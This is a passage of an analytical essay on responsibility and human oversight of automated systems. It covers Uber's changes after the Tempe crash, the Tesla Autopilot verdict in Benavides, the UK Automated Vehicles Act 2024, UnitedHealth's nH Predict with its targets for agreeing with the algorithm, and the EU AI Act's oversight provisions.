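| The car delayed emergency braking and would not brake hard just to soften an impact | It brakes at once, even if it can only reduce the force of a collision |
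| Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking | Both systems stay on, with different radar frequencies and rules for which takes priority |
| One operator watched the road and took notes | Two operators share the work, and the driver only watches the road |
| Supervisors rarely checked attention | A camera system sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds |
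| Operators drove for long periods | They spend at most four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two |
| Nobody worked solely on safety | A separate safety department is independent of the developers, and any employee can ask for testing to stop |

Uber's own simulation suggested that the new software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. The company also reported that removing the one-second pause had not increased false alarms, though it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. Of the changes, those to the Volvo's braking reflect worst on Uber's earlier decisions, because they show that engineers could make the two systems work together once the company decided they should. Uber also admitted that it had underestimated how difficult the operators' task was, according to Streetsblog USA.

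Tempe put rocks in the middle of the road to replace a decorative brick path that had looked like a place to cross. The crash also strongly influenced guidance that Pennsylvania published in July 2018. Companies that wanted a permit had to explain how they would deal with inattentive operators, and testing above 25 mph required either a second operator or enhanced training for a lone operator. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one, each after officials had asked it for more information.

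Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change the rules for other companies. When the NTSB published its findings in November 2019, it asked the state to require and review a safety plan before any company began testing. Until Arizona did so, another company could test a car there with a lone operator, just as Uber had.

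## Two legal answers for automated cars: the Tesla verdict and the UK Automated Vehicles Act

Uber trained Vasquez to supervise its software and could have checked on her by video. People who buy a car with driver assistance do similar work with no special training and no supervisor. In the United States, the driver generally remains responsible for watching the road, and a court may divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer after a crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance when the company behind a self-driving car must answer for how it drives.

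### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a dark road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but he still had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

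In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) pointed out that McGee was speeding, had been talking on the phone, and ran a stop sign while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. He admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Juries had been receptive to this kind of defence. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* recounts that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not chosen to rely on Autopilot. Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and the judge ruled before the trial that a reasonable jury could find the design defective.

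The plaintiffs had three complaints about the design. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although it could have used *geofencing* to restrict the system to suitable roads. It monitored drivers' attention by checking for hands on the wheel instead of using a camera. The automatic braking responded only to objects in the car's lane, and the Tahoe was parked off the road. The plaintiffs also complained that Tesla had given drivers inadequate warnings and exaggerated what Autopilot could do.

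Tesla replied that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It had warned drivers about Autopilot's limits, but McGee had not read the warnings. The plaintiffs' experts had identified no comparable car from that year with all the features they wanted, and Tesla thought they were only guessing that such a reckless driver would have behaved better with a different system.

This answers the complaint about braking well, since McGee was pressing the accelerator. It answers the complaint about roads less well, because a geofence would have taken effect before the phone fell, and McGee might have left the phone on the floor if he had been steering without help. Nobody can be certain of that, but a civil jury only has to find it more likely than not. The point about other cars is also weaker than it appears, because a car could have had one or two of the features without having all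 of them.

Judges have reached different conclusions about Tesla's marketing. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, hearing a Californian case about another fatal crash, found the name "Autopilot" misleading, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). That December a federal appeals court rejected a claim by investors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025), the court reasoned that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had in effect claimed only that drivers were safer with the technology than without it. Both rulings could be right, because investors ought to read a company's statements in full, while many drivers will know little more than the name.

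### A hand on the wheel and eyes on the floor

By Tesla's account, McGee kept one hand on the wheel while he felt around for the phone with the other. A system that checks only for hands on the wheel could easily have found nothing wrong, even though he was not looking at the road. A camera could have detected where he was looking. Uber installed cameras that do this in its test cars after the Tempe crash.

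Even a camera may react too late to a single lapse, because a car at 62 mph travels about 83 metres in three seconds. It should be more useful against bad habits. Marquette University Law School notes that McGee had triggered Autopilot's inattention warnings before. A system that locked out drivers with such a record would have stopped him from using Autopilot long before he dropped his phone.

The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added alerts and checks. The following April the regulator opened a review of whether the update worked, because some updated cars had since crashed. It was also concerned that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. According to Fortune (2025),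 regulators had also warned Musk against suggesting that Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" lets cars drive themselves, since this could lead to overreliance, crashes and deaths.

This resembles the autonomous weapon whose programmers knew its limits while its commanders answered for its use. Tesla knew what Autopilot could not do, and the driver was responsible for what happened. Warnings are supposed to pass that knowledge on to the driver, but McGee had not read them. He was at fault for that and for looking away from the road. But a company that sells a system to hundreds of thousands of people can be confident that many will skip the manual, and, unlike any individual driver, it can design the system to account for that.

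### From 33% of the blame to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The award against Tesla was $242,570,000, according to *Benavides v. Tesla*, a news report on the verdict. Of this, $200 million was *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The other $42.57 million was Tesla's 33% share of $129 million in compensation for the victims' losses. The judgment does not require Tesla to pay the remaining $86 million, which was McGee's share. Dividing the blame protects a company from paying for the driver's fault, but an injured bystander may never collect the driver's share if the driver cannot afford to pay it.

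The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) explains that, to award punitive damages, the jury had to consider whether Tesla had been grossly negligent, meaning so careless that it showed a "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's lives, safety or rights. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that this punishes Tesla for an accident that was mainly the driver's fault. But punitive damages depend on how bad the company's own conduct was, not on its percentage share of responsibility for one crash, so a company could be recklessly indifferent to a danger in every car it sells and still be less to blame than the driver for a particular death.

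The size of the award is harder to defend, because reasonable people disagree even about how to calculate its limit. Tesla says that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it owes. The two sides also agreed on a limit before the trial, but Michigan Public (2025) reports that they interpret it differently. If the limit is three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the company owes about $172 million in compensation and punitive damages combined. If the limit is three times the full $129 million, it is $387 million, and the jury's $200 million in punitive damages stands. Tesla also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on evidence that Tesla considers materially identical.

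In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the company, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict.

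### Judging a design years later

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. A manufacturers' association adds that the verdict punishes companies for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

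A whole industry can have bad standards, as the plaintiffs' lawyers argue, but liability improves a design only if engineers can tell what they should have done. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) has to infer that the jury accepted the complaints about which roads the system could be used on and how it monitored drivers. Another carmaker cannot learn from the verdict whether a camera alone would have been enough, or whether a geofence would have made the camera unnecessary, though a regulator could have answered both questions before anybody was hurt.

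Hindsight also makes it hard for a jury to judge a design fairly. The jurors knew which danger had killed someone, whereas the engineers had to weigh many possible dangers and the lives that driver assistance might save. Tesla complains that the jurors also heard about other crashes and about Musk's predictions for future cars, which had little to do with a 2019 Model S. This objection is weaker for the crashes than for the predictions, because earlier crashes can show what a company knew if they are similar enough, though Tesla denies that these were.

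Lawsuits are also easier for the company than for the family. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). The manufacturer holds much of the evidence. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of mishandling the car's crash data, although the company says the judge found no bad faith and no harm to their case. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for conduct she called "willful" and "deliberate".

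Most such cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026 Tesla settled the Californian case, in which a Model S on Autopilot had hit a fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver and severely injuring his brother. IT之家 reports that Tesla usually settles fatal cases shortly before trial and keeps the terms confidential. A family may be wise to accept a settlement, but it leaves no public finding about what went wrong, so other drivers and engineers learn little from the death.

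### A car that needs nobody to watch the road

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a *self-driving test*. To pass, a car must be designed to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions. "Autonomously" means that the car's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the road in order to intervene immediately. A system that relies on an attentive driver, as Autopilot did, therefore fails the test however well it steers, and its driver remains subject to the ordinary law.

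If a car passes, the transport secretary may authorise it. The authorisation says where the car may drive itself and how its occupant switches the feature on and off, and it assigns responsibility to these parties:

- The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the test. It must have a good reputation and sound finances, and be capable of carrying out its duties competently. A public register names it.
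- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the car who could take control but isn't controlling it. Some authorised cars need one for part of the journey.
- The *licensed operator* oversees journeys that need no user-in-charge, such as those of a driverless taxi. It is responsible for detecting problems on the way and dealing with them.

The user-in-charge cannot be convicted of an offence arising from the way the car drives while its self-driving feature is on. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety body, explains that she remains responsible for other things, such as keeping the car roadworthy and taking control when the car prompts her to. She must still be fit and licensed to drive, and she loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to.

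The car signals her to take over with a *transition demand*, which starts a countdown called the transition period. The demand must be one she can perceive, even if she has a disability, and the period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving itself safely during this period. When the period ends, it must alert her again and deal safely with the situation if she has not responded.

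These rules come closer than the Florida judgment to the principle that responsibility should not exceed ability. The Act does not expect anyone to monitor a car for hours and then intervene within a second, as Vasquez's job required. It also requires a company to be judged competent before it takes responsibility, instead of leaving a jury to assess its competence after a death.

### Candour and advertising

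If an authorised car does something for which a driver could be prosecuted, it commits a *traffic infraction* under the Act. The transport secretary can order the company to prevent a repetition, make it compensate road users, fine it, or suspend the car's authorisation. These are civil sanctions, although Shoosmiths, a law firm, describes the company as primarily responsible for offences. An infraction does not by itself make anybody a criminal, so there may be nobody to convict if a self-driving car kills someone by driving in a way that could send a human driver to prison.

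The Act's criminal penalties for companies mainly amount to a duty of candour. A company that gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds required information, commits an offence unless it took all reasonable care. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

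The government can require each company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for this information. If the company breaks the rules, the nominated person also commits the offence, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are liable if they consented to the offence or connived at it. It is much easier to establish who was responsible for a safety report than for a weak safety culture like Uber's. However, the nominated person needs enough authority in the company to find out the truth, or they could become a moral crumple zone.

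The Act also covers advertising. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) describes regulations that reserve eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving", for cars that have passed the official authorisation process. A company that used "Full Self-Driving" to sell an unauthorised car in Britain would therefore risk prosecution. "Autopilot" is not among the eight, but it is a separate offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself. The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison and a fine. In Florida, by contrast, a jury considered what drivers had been led to expect, but only six years after the crash.

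### The same crash in Florida and Britain

Suppose a woman is watching a film in a car that is steering itself along a main road at night at 60 mph. The software fails to recognise a broken-down van, and the car gives no warning before it kills a man standing behind the van.

In Florida, if the car's system was sold as driver assistance, she should have been watching the road, and the film would be strong evidence of negligence. She might face prosecution, as Vasquez did. The man's family could also sue the manufacturer, but would have to prove that a defect helped cause his death. If a jury awarded $10 million in compensation and divided the blame as it did in Benavides, the manufacturer would pay $3.3 million and the driver would be responsible for the rest.

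If the Act were fully in force and the woman had been in an authorised car on an authorised road in Britain, she would not have committed a driving offence, because the law would not have required her to watch the road. A separate rule against screens could still apply to her, unless the government changes it. The transport secretary could investigate the company and suspend the car's authorisation. Ashfords, another law firm, expects that where a car needs no user-in-charge, compensation may fall to the operator, the self-driving entity or an insurer.

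The result would change if the British car were not authorised, because she would then be an ordinary driver, as she was in Florida. McGee would be one too, because Autopilot would have failed the Act's self-driving test and he was partly controlling the car with his foot. The Act provides immunity only where somebody has already established that the car doesn't need its occupant's attention.

Now suppose the car asks her to take over before it reaches the van. The Act does not fix the length of the transition period, so assume that she has ten seconds. Under UK Parliament's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), her position depends on when the crash happens and what she has done:

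| Time after the demand | What she is doing | Can she be convicted for the way the car drove? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Still watching the film | No, because the transition period has not ended |
| 8 seconds | Steering, having taken over a second earlier | No, if the crash results from what the car did earlier and she drove as carefully and competently as the circumstances allowed |
| 12 seconds | Still watching the film | Yes, unless the crash results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response |

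The exception at 12 seconds could matter because, if the car continued at 60 mph until it hit the van, it probably failed to respond safely when she did nothing. She might therefore keep her immunity even though she ignored the demand. The company could not avoid responsibility just by proving that an alarm had sounded.

In Florida she would count as the driver at all three times. A jury would probably blame her less if she crashed one second after taking the wheel than if she had ignored a warning for 12 seconds. But neither she nor the manufacturer could know beforehand how much warning the jury would consider enough.

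The British rules are clearer, but she still has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, and she will need the car's data to do that. Access to this data is one of the main unsettled issues for insurers, according to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The Act allows the government to make companies share data, including with insurers. Unless users can also obtain the data, a driver could have a right to immunity but no practical way to establish it.

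### How much warning is enough

A motorist taking over from an automated car can grab the steering wheel quickly, but like Bainbridge's process operators, she needs time to understand the current situation. She has to notice the other vehicles, judge their speeds and work out why she needs to take over. After months of letting the car drive, she may be out of practice at all of this.

A longer transition period would help, but the car would have to anticipate its limits further ahead. At 70 mph, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds and 940 metres in thirty. It can easily give thirty seconds' warning of the end of a motorway that appears on its map, but not of a ladder that has just fallen off a lorry. The Act sensibly requires the car to drive safely throughout the transition period, so it must be able to handle the ladder itself. Manufacturers may find this difficult, and nobody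 yet knows how much skill regulators will demand before authorising a car.

The general safety standard is also unsettled. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles, listed in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. Among other things, cars should predict hazards, adapt to the weather, respond to the emergency services and stay within their design limits. They should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* supports this standard, which it considers materially higher than the average driver's, and approves of describing behaviour instead of setting numerical targets.

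Descriptions suit the variety of situations on a road, but they leave room for argument about whether a particular car is safe enough. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne of the law firm Stewarts object that under the draft, cars need only "be considerate around" vulnerable road users, which seems weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. They also criticise the draft for concentrating on cars not yet on the road and for leaving out data collection and cyber security.

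Testing before authorisation will miss some faults, so the Act requires the government to monitor authorised cars and publish its conclusions every year. It also provides for safety inspectors. Their reports may include findings about causes but not opinions on blame, so that companies and regulators can learn from a crash without waiting for a court ruling.

### Pilots before the full rules

The transport secretary cannot authorise any car under the Act until Parliament has approved the safety principles, so the user-in-charge's immunity has not yet protected anyone. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The government aims to have the whole system in place in the second half of 2027.

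In the meantime, the government is running a pilot scheme that for the first time allows cars to operate on public roads without a human driver. According to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*, companies need several approvals under older laws, plus a permit under the 2024 Act if they carry passengers. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced the permit rules in April. Waymo, Wayve and Baidu all planned trials in London for 2026, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*. A passenger service there also needs Transport for London's consent. Its commissioner, Andy Lord, has said that no autonomous vehicle currently operating in the UK meets the city's requirements.

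## Insurance reviewers measured by agreement with an algorithm

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road once the government has accepted that the car doesn't need supervision. The largest American health insurer kept people in charge of its decisions but, according to its internal documents, also set them a target for agreeing with software.

The decisions concern Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, which is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically entitles patients to up to 100 days in a nursing home if they need skilled care. Medicare Advantage insurers are supposed to cover the same services, but they decide when a patient no longer qualifies. Several hired NaviHealth to manage this. UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth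 in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the company in four 2023 articles for STAT, a medical news outlet. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the articles.

### From an estimate to a denial

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay. A case manager, often a therapist by training, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses. She also answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to eat with a spoon or get to the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and produces a report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder,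 heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it estimated 17 days.

The case manager then collects the patient's medical records and either asks for more time or recommends that payment stop. A physician employed as a medical director makes the final decision. If the director decides against the patient, the insurer stops paying, and the patient has to leave, pay the bill or appeal.

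Frances Walter, who was 85 and lived alone, went into a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The software estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A NaviHealth medical director cited this figure in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Two days later, her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued its denial, and it stopped paying on the 17th day. The nursing home's notes from that month recorded extreme pain, and she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. She spent her life savings on her care. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

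Walter's case predates UnitedHealth's purchase of NaviHealth and the reported targets, so it is not evidence of the targets' effects. It does show that a physician could use the estimate as if it were a finding about the patient. NaviHealth says it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to tell families and nursing homes what care a patient may need. The physician did make the decision in Walter's case, but he supported it with a number the tool could have produced before she began to recover.

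The estimate is also a poor measure of need. It is based on an average, so patients who are sicker than average may need longer. Ziad Obermeyer, who researches bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that past stays also depended on whether patients had family support, an accessible home and money. When people left because they could not pay, their stays were recorded as short, which may lower the estimate for other patients. A reviewer who knows the patient can correct for this. Several former employees considered the tool helpful and objected only to how managers applied it.

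### A target of 1%

According to internal documents, NaviHealth set its case managers a goal for 2022 of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with a projected total of 100 days could stay 101 days between them.

This leaves a little room for judgment. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If each stayed 17 days, she would have about 580 patients and 9,860 projected days a year. One percent of that is 99 days, enough to give seven patients an extra two weeks each if everybody else left on the projected date. She could give more if other patients left early, because the 2023 target counted people who soon went home or back to hospital.

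She could also miss the target without making any mistakes. Suppose the estimates are right on average, she always judges correctly, and individual stays vary around their estimates with a standard deviation of half the average stay. Over 580 patients, the total would vary by about 2% from one year to the next (0.5 / √580). She would exceed a 3% limit by chance in about 7% of years, and a 1% limit in about 31%. The assumed spread is illustrative, but recovery times do vary widely. A case manager whose total is rising above the limit can bring it down only by getting patients out sooner.

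A target for agreement with the algorithm can cancel a duty to judge independently without changing anybody's formal powers. The case manager may still ask for more time, but every extra day counts against her, whether or not the patient needs it. If the software underestimates many stays, a case manager who corrects every one of them will score worse than a colleague who accepts the estimates without opening a file. Training cannot solve this, because she may know what the patient needs and also know that saying so will lower her score.

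NaviHealth's training materials made it harder to disagree with the algorithm's projection. If a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave, the materials told case managers to reply that the projection came from similar patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company says it meant this response to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but the response puts the burden of proof on the person who has seen the patient.

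Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told Ross and Herman that NaviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Other former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. NaviHealth says that the target was one of several measures, that it never applied to an individual patient's care, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when somebody missed it.

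The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the evidence for how harshly managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. A company could reasonably use projections to find case managers whose patients stay unusually long, since nursing homes have billed Medicare for unnecessary care and most patients would rather be at home. But a supervisor looking for unnecessary stays would have to read the patients' files, and would have little reason to worry about a total 2% over the projection.

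The target in these documents applied to case managers, but physicians made the denials. It could still affect the physicians' decisions, because a case manager with few days left under the target will ask for fewer extensions, so physicians will see fewer arguments for letting a patient stay. When case managers did object, it often made little difference. After complaints in 2021 that one physician kept overturning recommendations for more care, a supervisor told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

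### Whose reasons the decisions followed

The tracking condition required the decisions to respond to Medicare's main reason for paying, which is that a patient needs skilled care, such as intravenous medicine. In 2021 NaviHealth employees reported two patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics on the software's predicted discharge date. The employees had marked them as not ready to leave, but the company stopped paying. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told a Senate inquiry about a similar patient, whose projected stay was 13.2 days but who was prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that.

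If these accounts are accurate, the patient's need for treatment could change without changing the decision, whereas a longer projection would probably have kept the payments going. The decisions therefore followed the projection, which depended only on the facts that somebody had entered, usually early in the stay.

UnitedHealth's executives had financial reasons for keeping to the algorithm. In a 2022 paper, managers at Optum, the division that ran NaviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. The system may have served the executives' aims quite well, but saving money does not justify refusing care that the insurer has promised to cover.

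An investigator tracing the decision would start with the medical director, who formally made it. But the case manager often knew more about the patient, and neither of them had set the 1% target. To hold the right people responsible, the investigator would have to ask who chose the target, who approved it, and whether they had checked how many patients needed longer than the software predicted. NaviHealth could not point to any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy. The target also makes accuracy harder to study, because if managers push patients out on the projected date, the projection will look correct in the records.

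### What the courts have and have not found

In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, in a case known as *Lokken*. The families, who also want to represent other policyholders, allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" (complaint, quoted in the law review article *AI-Generated Denials*). UnitedHealth denies this. It says that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria, and that it does not reward employees for using a tool to deny care. Humana, another insurer that used NaviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit and likewise says that physicians decide on each denial individually (*Answer to Amended Complaint*, 2025).

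No court has yet decided the dispute over how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the *Lokken* claims because federal law overrides them, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case now depends largely on whether the company kept that promise.

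The promise is ambiguous, and how the court interprets it could decide the case. UnitedHealth may be able to show that a physician approved every denial. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade the court that a physician who merely confirms a projection has not made the decision the policy promised.

Evidence about incentives therefore matters, and the plaintiffs have won access to some of it. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care. The company must also disclose how its internal AI review board oversaw the tool, but not the source code or data. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins postponed deciding whether UnitedHealth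 used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but the company brought in new managers and new software at the same time, so it is unclear which caused it.

The plaintiffs want damages for overpaying, arguing that their premiums paid for a review by clinicians that they did not get. In response, UnitedHealth invokes the *filed-rate doctrine*, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) objected that the company had raised this defence far too late, but on 1 September the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed it and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court's earlier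 *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) called for the request to certify a class by the end of December and for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the parties have since had to propose new dates. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists no ruling on class certification or on the merits.

### What appeals can show

The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, repeats the lawsuit's claims that the tool has a 90% error rate and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The error rate comes from the share of denials that were reversed on review. If both figures described the same denials, patients would appeal 20 out of every 10,000 and win 18 times. This would prove that 18 denials were wrong but reveal almost nothing about the 9,980 that nobody appealed. People may be more likely to appeal if they have strong cases or relatives with time to fight. A reversal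 also shows that the denial was wrong, but not necessarily that the software was.

The 0.2% is unlikely to describe nursing-home patients in any case. In 2022, Medicare's contractors recorded more than 227,000 fast-track appeals from Medicare Advantage patients whose insurers had stopped covering their rehabilitation. If only 0.2% of decisions to stop coverage were appealed this way, insurers would have made over 113 million such decisions that year, in a programme that covered about 31 million people.

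Patients who do not appeal may still have good grounds for doing so. Dolores Millam could not put weight on her broken leg when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying in August 2020, soon after the 15 days the software had predicted. She lost her first two appeals and won the third that November. By then, the nursing home had billed her almost $40,000 and her daughter had made about 100 phone calls.

One former case manager said that when a patient won an appeal, her supervisor had her request new medical records at once so the company could begin another review, which nearly always ended in another denial. NaviHealth says it may issue a new denial because the patient's circumstances have changed or because it disagrees with the contractor. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that her patients appealed too often. Appeals could have warned the company about bad denials, but a case manager has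 a reason to discourage them if managers count them against her.

### Rules that require a clinician's judgment

Federal rules restricting how Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms took effect in January 2024, as KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reported. Insurers must decide what is medically necessary from each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores them. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency in charge, told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician has to reassess the patient first.

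A physician who signs a denial without looking at the patient's condition violates these requirements. Enforcing them would have helped Frances Walter. But they regulate the grounds for a decision and do not directly limit how an insurer evaluates the people who make it. A case manager could reassess every patient, record each one's circumstances and still recommend denials to meet her target. An auditor reading the file would find an individual assessment and might never learn about the target.

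Requiring a physician's involvement can even be bad for the patient. Until November 2023, NaviHealth's internal rules prevented nurses and therapists from approving skilled care for most permanent nursing home residents. They had to send these requests to a physician, and a current and a former employee said the physicians almost always refused. NaviHealth disputes this, although it says it does not know its denial rates. It says the cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

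An older ruling may apply more directly to the targets. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that those handling Medicare claims could not deny claims by blanket rules without legal authority. Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, argues that building an algorithm into performance goals violates this principle. NaviHealth says its physicians assess patients individually. Edelman's argument seems sound if managers enforced the target as the former employees describe, but it would be much easier to apply a rule that prohibited insurers from rewarding or disciplining reviewers based on whether they agree with a projection.

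States may find it hard to impose such a rule on Medicare Advantage, since the federal law that defeated several of the *Lokken* claims could also override a state statute. In the summer of 2026, two senators demanded records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, about their use of AI in denying care after a hospital stay, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines* (2026).

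An insurer could check whether its reviewers are too generous without measuring their agreement with the software. It could have other clinicians reassess a random sample of patients, including those who never appealed, without seeing the software's projection, and count both unnecessary days and premature denials. Case managers would then have as much reason to request necessary days as to refuse unnecessary ones.

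## The European Union's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many more kinds of decision than the American rules for Medicare Advantage, which require a clinician to reassess a patient before an insurer stops paying. The Act also regulates the conditions in which people check the software. Article 14 mainly covers how the provider builds a system, and Article 26 covers how the deployer uses it.

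Both articles apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include deciding who receives public benefits, selecting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, so the software in the invented benefits office would qualify. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act exempts military systems, so it would not cover Patriot.

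### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider that sells software to overloaded offices can foresee that some caseworkers will approve the software's recommendations without reading them, so it arguably has to plan for that.

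Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The benefits office's supplier could display each payslip beside the income figure, and its instructions could also limit each reviewer to sixty claims a day. It has little commercial reason to include that limit, because the office is buying the software to get through claims faster.

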